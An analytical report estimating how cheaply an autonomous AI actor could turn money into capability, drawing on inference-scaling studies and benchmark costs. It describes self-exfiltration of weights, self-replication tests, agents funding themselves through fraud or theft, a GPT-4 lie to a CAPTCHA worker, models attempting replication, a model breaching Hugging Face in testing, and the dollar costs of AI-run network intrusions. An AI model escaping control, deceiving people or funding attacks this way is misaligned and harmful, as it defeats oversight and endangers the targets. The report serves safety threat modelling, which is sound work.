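# The exchange rate between money and capability for an autonomous AI actor

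## What the exchange rate between money and capability means

An autonomous AI actor is an AI system that nobody directs and nobody can readily switch off. The exchange rate between money and capability describes how well such a system could turn each into the other. The system needs computing power to keep running, and computing power costs money. With more computing power, an AI model can often do harder tasks, some of which may bring in money to buy more computing power. If the income exceeds the cost of earning it, the system can keep itself going and perhaps grow. Otherwise it runs down its starting funds or depends on somebody who pays its bills.

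*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats this loop as the economic core of an AI system that sustains itself without ongoing human participation. The paper sorts AI agents into four levels of independence. At level one, a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing power and means of payment, and can end the operation by withdrawing them. An agent at level two earns enough to cover its own costs but still depends on a particular host or account, so whoever controls it can shut the agent down, however much money the agent has. At level three, the agent runs copies of itself on several hosts, and at level four it also rewrites its own code and strategies as conditions change.

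Prices determine whether an agent moves from level one to level two. Qu and colleagues regard fully self-sustaining agents as a near-term possibility, though they concede there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods in realistic conditions. They also note that the field lacks comprehensive benchmarks that measure an agent's revenue and costs together. An agent can complete a paid task and still lose money on it, and a benchmark that records only completion won't show the loss.

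### Tokens, weights and agents

A large language model is a program that reads text and continues it. It works in tokens, units of text that are often a short word or a piece of a longer one, and providers charge for its use by the token. The model consists of weights, a very large file of numbers that the developer sets during training. Training is a one-off expense, which is enormous for a leading model. Inference compute is the computing power the finished model uses each time someone runs it. An autonomous actor would start with a model that someone else had already paid to train, so inference is the expense that matters to it.

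Anyone with a model's weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Many developers keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's program send text to the developer's computers and get text back. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and models released this way are called open-weight models.

A model on its own only produces text. An agent is a model plus a program called the harness. The harness carries out the actions the model writes, such as running a command, opening a web page or sending a message, and feeds the results back to the model as new text. The model then writes the next action, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task or exhausts its inference budget, which is the most tokens or dollars it may use on one attempt. Each cycle uses tokens, so a long task can cost much more than a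 question in a chat window.

With a larger budget, an agent can reason longer before it acts, take more steps, check its work and recover from mistakes. It can also make several attempts and keep the best, or switch to a stronger model at a higher price per token. Repeated attempts help most where success is easy to recognise, as when a program either passes its tests or fails them. They help much less where each failure has consequences, as when a client receives bad work and will seldom wait for repeated new versions.

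Qu and colleagues list paid digital labour and automated trading among the ways an agent could turn capability into money, and theft is another obvious one. They expect the agent to hold its funds in a cryptocurrency wallet because it has no legal identity and so can't open a bank account. After fees, losses, freezes and seizures, it may therefore have much less to spend than it earned.

### Three kinds of actor, three kinds of price

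What a dollar buys depends on how the actor gets access to a model. The first case is a model that has copied its own weights to computers its developer does not control, which is known as self-exfiltration. This actor does not buy tokens, but it needs enough GPUs, the specialised chips that run large models, to hold the weights in memory. If it rents them, it pays by the hour whether or not it is using them, so its cost per token depends on how fully it uses the machines. It also faces a minimum outlay, since half the necessary hardware would not run the model at half the quality. In return, it has the full capability of the stolen model, and no provider can refuse its requests. Its hardware bill is the hardest of the three to estimate because developers of the leading closed models generally do not publish the models' size.

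By contrast, an agent that pays for a model through an API has a harness, instructions, stored notes and a paid account, all of which fit on a small rented server. It can buy as little as a dollar's worth of access to a frontier model, at a price that includes the provider's margin. But the provider handles every request, can inspect the traffic and can close the account.

Such an agent also cannot copy the model it runs on. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research tested whether Claude and GPT models, which are available only through APIs, could copy an AI system to a new machine. Those models had no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model, to copy instead. An API agent that "replicates" therefore creates either another customer of the same provider or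 an agent that runs on a different model.

The remaining case is an agent built on an open-weight model. It can legally download the weights for free and run them on rented hardware, or pay a hosting company by the token. Air and colleagues ran a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) on two H100 GPUs, and another with 27 billion on a single A100. Both chips are standard data-centre equipment. Once the agent has a copy running on its own hardware, no model provider can cut it off, but its capability is limited to that of the best published model it can afford to run.

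An actor could also mix these arrangements by running an open-weight model for routine steps and buying tokens from a stronger model for the few steps the open-weight model can't handle. The price of a task then depends on how often those harder steps occur and whether the actor can identify them.

### Two quantities

Capability gained per added dollar measures how much more an actor can do when it spends more. Take a fixed set of tasks and a fixed model, and suppose that the model succeeds on a share *p*₁ of the tasks at a budget of *b*₁ dollars per attempt and on a share *p*₂ at a larger budget *b*₂. The gain per added dollar is

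(*p*₂ − *p*₁) / (*b*₂ − *b*₁),

in percentage points of success per dollar. On a graph of success rate against budget, the inference scaling curve, this is the slope. It has no single value for a model: it changes with the tasks and with the point on the curve at which the spending starts.

The return ratio measures whether an activity pays for the inference it consumes. If an activity brings in a gross income *Y*, of which a share *u* is usable, and the inference behind it costs *C*, the return ratio is

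*uY* / *C*.

If the ratio is above 1, the activity pays for its own inference. Failed attempts count towards *C*, since the actor pays for those tokens. The ratio leaves out expenses such as outside tools, storage and transaction fees, which Qu and colleagues include in their proposed break-even condition.

Suppose an agent takes jobs that pay $100 on success and nothing on failure, and can use $80 of each payment. It spends its whole budget on every attempt. The invented figures below show its average result per attempt at three budgets.

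| Budget | Success rate | Usable income | Return ratio | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 20% | $16 | 1.6 | $6 |
| $20 | 35% | $28 | 1.4 | $8 |
| $40 | 45% | $36 | 0.9 | −$4 |

Raising the agent's budget from $10 to $20 increases its success rate by 15 percentage points, or 1.5 points per added dollar. Raising it from $20 to $40 adds only half a point per dollar. Each point is worth 80 cents in usable income, so extra spending pays for itself as long as each added dollar adds at least 1.25 points. It stops paying for itself somewhere between $20 and $40, even though the agent is more capable at $40 than at any smaller budget.

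The best budget also depends on what is scarce. If the agent can find only a few jobs, it should spend $20 on each, which leaves a surplus of $8 per job, compared with $6 if it spends $10. If jobs are plentiful and cash is short, it should split the same $20 between two jobs, which brings in $32 on average instead of $28. At that rate, $1,000 becomes $1,600 after one round of jobs. The growth lasts only while the agent can find more work at the same price and collect its pay promptly, and it may be able to do neither in a real market.

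A harmful task does not have to pay for itself. In the example, the agent could spend its $600 surplus on a cyberattack that earns nothing, and how far it got would depend on the slope of the scaling curve for that kind of attack. This is the main reason a high return ratio in ordinary work matters for safety. An actor with a large stolen or donated fund can also buy dangerous capability without earning anything.

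### Ability and propensity

Both quantities concern ability. They don't cover propensity, which is whether a model would set out to earn money and escape control without instructions to do so. Air and colleagues make this distinction for self-replication, where propensity is whether a system seeks to copy itself and capability is whether it would succeed if it tried. They cite earlier experiments in which researchers gave models access to a cluster of servers, and more than half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure. Because these settings were staged, the results are weak evidence of how often a model would do the same in ordinary use.

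The prices matter whatever an AI's own propensities turn out to be, because a person can supply the motive. Air and colleagues count deliberate release by humans as a separate threat from AI agents acting on their own initiative. Qu and colleagues imagine a developer who launches a self-funding agent for profit, or as an open-ended experiment, and then loses interest while the agent keeps running.

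### From replication tests to safety thresholds

The question grew out of tests of autonomous replication. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes this ability as combining making money to fund operations, acquiring computing resources, installing and maintaining copies on new systems, and adapting to obstacles. In 2023 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated GPT-4 and Claude on parts of it. The models could navigate websites to obtain computing resources and set up basic inference servers, and GPT-4 got a human worker to help with a CAPTCHA by claiming to have impaired vision. A year later OpenAI tested GPT-4o on tasks such as loading an open-source language model on a cloud account. GPT-4o completed some of the substeps but scored 0% on the full tasks across 100 trials. That score is now out of date, since by May 2026 open-weight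 models tested by Air and colleagues were breaking into deliberately vulnerable test servers and installing working copies of themselves.

While models were still failing these tests, developers added replication to their safety frameworks, which commit them to stronger safeguards as models become more capable. Anthropic's September 2023 policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels, and made signs of autonomous replication one trigger for the third level, ASL-3. In October 2024 the company downgraded this trigger to a "checkpoint", which would prompt further evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards but would not automatically require them. Anthropic defined the checkpoint as the ability to carry out a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours.

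The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company had wanted some threshold in place while it developed a better sense of the threats, but came to believe that replication abilities at the levels it had first considered did not call for ASL-3. The thresholds in the July 2026 version cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not replication. The research threshold does include cost, since models can meet it by replacing Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the competitive cost.

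OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025 and gave a different reason. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split up an earlier category called Model Autonomy. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, with thresholds that trigger safeguards, while autonomous replication and adaptation became a Research Category, which OpenAI studies without such thresholds. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI judged that the threat models for replication were not yet mature enough to make it a Tracked Category, but said it might do so later.

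Anthropic's explanation is a judgement about how much protection a given level of ability requires, and OpenAI's is about how well anyone can describe how ability would lead to catastrophe. Neither depends on a finding that AI models cannot replicate. The weakness of OpenAI's standard is that a system that can cover its own costs could do damage in a way nobody had described in advance. Estimates of cost and income would supply part of the missing threat model, because they help predict how large such an actor could become and how fast.

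OpenAI's definition of replication also excludes anything that depends on capabilities it tracks elsewhere. An agent that funded itself by sophisticated hacking would fall under the cybersecurity category, but one that supported itself through freelance work or simple fraud would not. OpenAI has since designated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level, in *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026. Astra was the first model to receive that label. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that two weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced a rewrite of the whole framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during testing.

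## What a task costs when a model gets a large budget

The price of a task depends on how many tokens the agent uses, what the provider charges for each kind of token, and how many attempts the agent needs. Agents use far more tokens than chatbots do. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), Bai, Huang and colleagues ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. On average, a problem took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code.

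### How a bill adds up

A model retains nothing between calls, so at every step the harness sends it the record of the task so far, including the instructions, its earlier actions and their results. Providers cache the processed text to avoid processing it again, and they charge much less for input the model reads from the cache. A bill can therefore contain four kinds of token with separate prices: new input, input written to the cache, input read from it, and output. Output has the highest price because the model generates it one token at a time.

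In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million tokens of fresh input and $50 per million of output. Reading from the cache cost 90% less than fresh input, and writing to it cost 25% more. Suppose an agent at these prices starts with 25,000 tokens of instructions. At each of 100 steps it writes 1,000 tokens and gets 4,000 tokens of results back. If the cache works perfectly, the bill looks like this:

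| Kind of token | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to the cache | 520,000 | $12.50 | $6.50 |
| Read from the cache | 26,730,000 | $1.00 | $26.73 |
| Output | 100,000 | $50.00 | $5.00 |
| Total | 27,350,000 | | $38.23 |

Re-reading accounts for 98% of the tokens and 70% of the cost. Without a cache, the same run would cost $277.50. The cost grows faster than the number of steps because each step re-reads a longer record than the last. A 50-step run by the same agent would cost about $13, so doubling the steps nearly triples the cost. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge scientific ideas, raising an agent's message limit from 15 to 30 or 50 often increased its token use more than proportionally. Many harnesses limit this growth through compaction, which replaces older parts of the record with a summary. The agent may then have to pay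 again to recover a detail that the summary left out.

The discount on cached text can matter more than the headline price. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of fresh input and $40 per million of output (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). A price tracker, *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), lists cached input at $0.20 per million. At that rate, the re-reading in the example would cost about $5 instead of $27.

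Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model read 28.3 billion tokens and wrote 275 million over a full set of tests. At list prices, the output costs $11,000. The input would cost $5,660 if all of it came from the cache and $226,400 if none did. A harness that keeps rewriting earlier parts of the record, or pauses until the cache expires, brings the input cost closer to the higher figure.

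Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the same input and output prices and tied on Artificial Analysis's general index, but Astra cost about 40% as much per task. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents learn from experience in unfamiliar environments, the open-weight model Kimi K3 outperformed Claude Sonnet 5 and cost less per episode, even though its input and output prices were higher. Kimi K3 used an average of 0.56 million tokens per episode, compared with 0.73 million for Sonnet.

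Even when the model, task and prices are fixed, the bill is hard to predict. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs on the same problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. When they asked models to estimate their own token use before starting, every model tended to guess too low, and the estimates correlated only weakly or moderately with actual use (0.39 at best). A company with a credit line can cover an overrun, but an agent with a few hundred dollars could run out of money halfway through a job.

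### Cost per success

Cost per success takes account of failures by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number that succeeded. For a single problem, Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, express the same idea as

*C* / *R*,

where *C* is the expected cost of one attempt and *R* is the probability that it succeeds. If an attempt costs $5 and works one time in four, a success costs $20 on average. If the model never succeeds, the cost is infinite.

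The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last. This is often untrue of hard tasks, where a model may fail repeatedly because it lacks the same piece of knowledge each time. An average over many tasks can hide this. Suppose a model spends $10 per attempt on each of two tasks, and always solves the first and always fails the second. Its cost per success over the pair is $20, even though the first task costs $10 to solve and more attempts would never solve the second.

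The same model's cost per success can vary widely between harnesses. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, 2026) tested agents on ten real open-source programs, asking for an input that would crash each one. Three of the agents used the same open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, in different harnesses. With OpenCode, the model succeeded on all ten tasks for $8.58 in total, or $0.86 per success. It succeeded on only five with each of the other two harnesses, for $49.34 with Cybench ($9.87 per success) and $21.06 with EnIGMA ($4.21 per success). Lu and Chen suspect that these two harnesses cut off old history and so forced the model to repeat its analysis, but they ran each task only once and did not isolate the cause.

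As the budget grows, cost per success usually falls at first and then rises. The agent from the previous section succeeded on 20% of its jobs with a budget of $10, 35% with $20 and 45% with $40. If it spends its whole budget each time, a success costs $50, $57 and $89 respectively. Now suppose that $2 is barely enough to read the client's files, so the agent succeeds on only 1% of jobs at that budget. A success then costs $200. Raising the budget from $2 to $10 lowers the cost per success because the agent can finish more of the jobs it starts. Above $10, each extra dollar adds fewer successes than the average dollar before it, so the cost per success rises.

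The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, and the security company Irregular found this dip on difficult security tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* attributes the later rise to runs that could no longer succeed because the model had made a fatal error, taken a fruitless path or met a problem it could not solve. More budget only prolonged these runs. The software agents that Bai and colleagues studied behaved similarly. On a given problem, accuracy improved slightly between the cheapest run and the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, the agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files.

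Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, measured part of the range where a larger budget raises the cost per solve. They ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking-competition challenges that shares its name with the harness above. With at most $0.80 per attempt, the model solved 76.1% of the challenges at an average of $1.03 per solve. With at most $2.10, it solved 86.4% at an average of $1.45. The four or so extra challenges cost about $4.60 each. These costs per solve are probably three times too high, because the researchers appear to have divided the bill for three passes through the challenges by the average number solved in one. One model's bill is more than a single pass could have cost under the cap. The comparison between the two budgets still holds, because the error would inflate both by the same factor.

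A low cost per success can also be misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost in the same test, at $0.42 per solve, but it solved only 9.4% of the challenges because it refused more than 90% of attempts. Refusals use few tokens, so they barely raise the average. A low average doesn't help an agent that needs a particular task done if the model refuses that task.

The budget with the lowest cost per success is not always the best one. In the example of paid jobs, that budget is $10, which suits an agent short of cash but not one short of jobs.

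### Attempts of 50 and 100 million tokens

In their joint study, AISI and Irregular gave models released up to November 2025 much larger budgets than evaluators usually allow. AISI limited each attempt to 50 million tokens and used compaction to keep long runs going. Its runs cost around $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, meaning steps in which the model acts and sees the result. Its easier challenges cost under $1 per run on average. Medium challenges and most hard ones cost up to $20, and a few harder ones approached $100.

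About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, although AISI cautions that its samples were too small for precise success rates. Testing at this scale is expensive because an evaluator has to run many tasks many times to measure a rate. An actor that wants one particular result can stop at the first success, so its spending may be closer to the cost of a few runs than to the cost of an evaluation.

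AISI has also given models 100 million tokens for a much longer task. The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, with a planted route through it. The full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the cost of a run at about $85 for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic's models. For the open-weight models, the estimated cost is $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

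These prices are per attempt, and some attempts got further than others. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model even when it was new. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) reports, from an earlier AISI paper, that the best run by Opus 4.6 completed 22 of the 32 steps. That run cost about $80 and took around ten hours. An actor could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run, but the extra attempts don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same point.

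In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the network. Bowley puts its price per token at five times that of Opus 4.6. If it used the same mix of tokens, a 100-million-token run would cost roughly $425.

On shorter security tasks, AISI could compare what two models cost for the same result. It averaged each model's cost per task over the tasks that both models solved every time. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, a 45-fold difference. Each pair has its own set of tasks, so the GLM and DeepSeek figures aren't directly comparable. AISI doesn't specify whether a task's cost covers one attempt or all five.

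The choice of tasks favours the cheaper models, because it leaves out every task they solve only sometimes or not at all. But it is the right comparison for routine work, since an actor that knows an open-weight model can do a task has little reason to pay for a better one. AISI found that the open-weight models it tested trailed closed ones by four to seven months in security work, so the set of tasks that can be done at these lower prices keeps growing.

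### Zero Energy

The Last Ones was small and weakly defended, so AISI built harder networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports the results for the hardest network so far. Zero Energy imitates the internal network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI developed it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices and has no planted route, so a model has to find its own way through.

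GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in the 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. For GPT-6 Astra, the medians were $429 and 42.6 hours. Both models cost between $10 and $11 per hour, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

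The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, but an attacker should expect to pay more. If that run was also the cheapest, an actor with only $50 would have about a 1 in 12 chance of success, and one that kept stopping runs at $50 and starting again would spend about $600 per success. An actor with enough money to let each run finish would typically pay $168.

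Several features of the test make the price hard to transfer to a real company:

- AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards. A customer using the public version would meet refusals and monitoring, and might be unable to buy the attack at all.
- Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. The price therefore includes nothing for avoiding detection, regaining lost access or starting again after an eviction.
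- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they started in roughly the position of an attacker who already had a foothold, so the price leaves out at least part of the cost of getting in.

The network's size could raise or lower the price. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which leaves fewer ways in but also less to navigate. AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' abilities. The results show that inference for a long attack on a hardened network can cost hundreds of dollars rather than tens of thousands, provided that no one is actively defending it.

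Success is less certain against real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges based on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, and neither solved any in the most difficult group. Irregular found that Astra's successful runs would have been substantially cheaper than Sol's if both models had the same token prices. But Astra's tokens cost two and a half times as much as Sol's when it launched, so a shorter run did not necessarily cost less. The cost of successful runs also leaves out what was spent on the 140 challenges Astra failed to solve.

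### Software, office work and mathematics

Outside security, it is less clear exactly what a buyer gets for the price. According to a July 2026 talk by Artificial Analysis, summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, the leading coding agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, cost over $4 per task. The Cursor coding tool with its Composer 2.5 model cost under 50 cents but was less capable.

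The best recent figure for a mixture of work comes from the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt in October to give equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. At its highest setting, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 44 minutes and $26.54 per task, the highest cost of the 73 models ranked. That cost average includes exam-style questions as well as long agent tasks, so the long tasks probably cost more than $26.54 each.

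Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index, the highest of any model. The score combines several kinds of measure, including how often a model avoids making things up, so dividing $26.54 by 65% does not give a cost per success. Artificial Analysis (2026) published June 2026 prices of $1.78 per task for Opus 4.8 and $3.25 for Claude Fable 5, but these were for an older version of the index. They can't be used to establish a trend, because the tasks have changed since then and some of the increase comes from longer work.

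For mathematics, the available cost figures are older than the success rates. Erol and colleagues calculated in 2025 that OpenAI's o3-mini brought the cost of solving a problem from the AIME, an American school competition, down to $2.03. They assumed that a human expert would take over wherever that was cheaper, so much of the $2.03 may have been the expert's fee for problems the model couldn't solve. Models have since moved on to much harder problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, but the score alone doesn't show whether the model spent cents or hundreds of dollars on each one.

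The table below collects the figures. A "run" or "task" price covers one attempt, whether or not it succeeded, while a price "per success" or "per solve" is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. A dash means there is no single figure.

| Date | Tasks | Model | Budget per attempt | Success | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | School competition maths | o3-mini, with human expert | – | – | $2.03 per solution | Erol and colleagues |
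| Models up to November 2025 | AISI security tasks | Several | 50M tokens | – | About $10 per run on average, under $60 at most | AISI |
| Models up to November 2025 | Irregular security challenges | Several | 1,000 turns | – | Under $1 to nearly $100 per run | AISI |
| July 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100M tokens | 22 of 32 steps in best run | About $85 per run | AISI, Bowley |
| July 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100M tokens | Not as far as Opus 4.6 | About $85 per run | AISI |
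| July 2026 | The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | 100M tokens | About as far as Opus 4.5 | About $46 per run | AISI |
| July 2026 | The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 100M tokens | Not as far as Sonnet 4.5 | $1.19 per run | AISI |
| July 2026 | Short security tasks | Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | – | 100%, by selection | $15.17 and $6.12 per task | AISI |
| July 2026 | Short security tasks | Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | – | 100%, by selection | $12.50 and $0.28 per task | AISI |
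| July 2026 | Hacking competition | DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | $1.03 per solve | Kassianik and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Hacking competition | DeepSeek V4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | $1.45 per solve | Kassianik and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Coding | Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | – | – | Over $4 per task | Conffab |
| October 2026 | Finding crashes in software | DeepSeek V4-Pro, OpenCode harness | 2 hours | 10 of 10 | $0.86 per success | Lu and Chen |
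| October 2026 | Finding crashes in software | DeepSeek V4-Pro, Cybench harness | 2 hours | 5 of 10 | $9.87 per success | Lu and Chen |
| November 2026 | Office work, coding, science, general | Claude Fable 5.2 | Highest setting | Index score of 65 | $26.54 per task | Artificial Analysis |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 12 of 12 | $168 per run (median) | Constantin |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | – | 11 of 11 completed | $429 per run (median) | Constantin |

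Most of these prices are small compared with the wages of a person who could do the same work. They vary by more than a factor of 100, and the model, the harness and the choice of tasks explain as much of that variation as the size of the budget does. The price of the closest matching task is therefore a better starting point for estimating what an autonomous actor could afford than an average over the table, which would mean very little.

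### What list prices leave out

Failed tasks usually cost more than successful ones. Bai and colleagues compared 230 software problems that all eight models solved with 100 that none did, and the models generally used more tokens on the second group. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million extra tokens per problem, while Kimi K2 used about two million extra. The models seemed unable to reliably recognise a hopeless task, so they kept searching and re-reading. A strict spending limit can reduce this waste, but the agent will also abandon some tasks it would have finished.

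The harness also costs money, because somebody has to build and maintain it, and some harnesses call extra models to summarise the record or suggest where to look. These helpers accounted for 7% of all tokens in Lu and Chen's experiments, which tested four methods of making agents more efficient. One method, PAgent, cut the cost of running OpenAI's Codex agent on ten tasks from $21.43 to $17.00 and raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. But when PAgent was used with EnIGMA, the cost rose from $21.06 to $23.22 and the success rate fell from 50% to 30%. Only about a quarter of all the comparisons showed a lower total cost without a lower success rate, so an actor can't count on buying a general-purpose fix for an expensive agent.

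Tools and data may cost more than a model's inference. Kassianik and colleagues also tested agents on investigating past security incidents, where each purchase of a web domain's ownership history cost $1.29, more than the inference for many of the paper's hacking challenges. Their totals exclude servers, storage and human analysts' time.

Human time can be the largest input that token spending leaves out. When AISI used AI models to look for weaknesses in its computing environment, one model found a serious flaw for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. But one of the methods, having a model search the source code, produced so many reports that AISI's most experienced engineers had to pick out the important ones. That method had seemed cheap to set up, but it took the most human time. An autonomous actor has no such engineers, so it must either pay for more inference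 to check its findings or act on some that are wrong.

Finally, a token's price can differ from what it costs the provider to produce, because the price can include a profit and a contribution towards training, or the provider may sell below cost to win customers. Anthropic charged 20% less for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, and it charges double for a faster mode of the same model. Neither price measures how much computing power a token takes. The same uncertainty affects the cost gap between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI ran both models through other companies but calculated their costs from the developers' advertised prices, and it warns that the real computing costs may differ.

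An agent that buys tokens through an API pays the list price. A model that runs on machines it rents can have higher or lower costs per token, because it avoids the provider's margin but lacks the thousands of customers whose requests keep a provider's hardware busy.

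## How much capability an added dollar buys

A larger budget usually makes a model succeed more often, but each added dollar tends to help less than the one before. AISI found that on its security tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The tenth doubling therefore costs 512 times as much as the first for about the same gain.

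### The logarithmic pattern

If *p*₀ is the success rate at a starting budget *b*₀, and *g* is the gain per doubling, the success rate at a budget *b* is

*p*(*b*) = *p*₀ + *g* log₂(*b*/*b*₀).

The gain per added dollar is the slope of this curve, *g*/(*b* ln 2). An added dollar therefore buys a tenth as much at a budget of $100 as at $10.

AISI gives a hypothetical example, in round numbers, of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The larger budget is 25 times the smaller one, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, which suggests a rough price of $0.20 per million tokens. The table applies that price and assumes every attempt uses its whole budget.

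| Budget in tokens | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Points per added dollar | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $0.40 | 5% | – | $8 |
| 4 million | $0.80 | 10.4% | 13.5 | $8 |
| 8 million | $1.60 | 15.8% | 6.7 | $10 |
| 16 million | $3.20 | 21.1% | 3.4 | $15 |
| 32 million | $6.40 | 26.5% | 1.7 | $24 |
| 50 million | $10.00 | 30% | 1.0 | $33 |

The average success costs about four times as much at the largest budget as at the smallest, and additional successes cost far more than the average. Between $6.40 and $10, each added dollar per attempt raises the success rate by about one percentage point, so each extra success costs about $100. If the same trend continued, reaching 100% would take another 13 doublings of the budget, to about $80,000 per attempt. Real curves tend to flatten before that. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from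 the AI risk research institute MIRI, found a plateau among the models of every release period it examined.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that this pattern arises because each larger budget is enough to complete another group of tasks that need more computing power. If five of 100 tasks need between 1 and 2 million tokens, another five need between 2 and 4 million, and so on, each doubling of the budget adds five successes.

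The curve for a single task may instead stay at zero until the budget covers the necessary work, then rise steeply. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Raising the budget from 5 to 10 million would have helped a model get further through the network but given it no chance of finishing. The logarithmic curve is therefore a reasonable guide for an actor that takes on many different tasks but a poor one for an actor that wants one particular result.

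Kassianik and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Flash scored only 0.9 points higher (uncertainty range −4.9 to +6.9) with a spending limit of $4.20 than with one of $2.10, a gain of less than half a point per added dollar. Higher spending also did not predict which agent was best at investigating past security incidents. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on that task with roughly a tenth as many tokens as the DeepSeek runs.

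### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

The early evidence for this pattern came from security tasks, and AISI warned that it might not hold elsewhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested it in other fields. They covered 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, though not every model took every test. The main experiment used six of them, three generations each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5 series, on five benchmarks:

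- TerminalBench sets tasks for an agent working at a computer's command line.
- SWE-Bench Pro asks for changes to real software projects.
- FrontierMath contains expert-level mathematics problems.
- Humanity's Last Exam contains specialist questions from many academic fields.
- HealthBench contains clinical conversations, which the researchers scored against checklists written by doctors. They used its hardest questions.

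They added earlier AISI results from The Last Ones, capped at 100 million tokens, and from 71 capture-the-flag tasks, capped at 50 million. In a capture-the-flag task, an agent proves it has broken into a system by retrieving hidden text.

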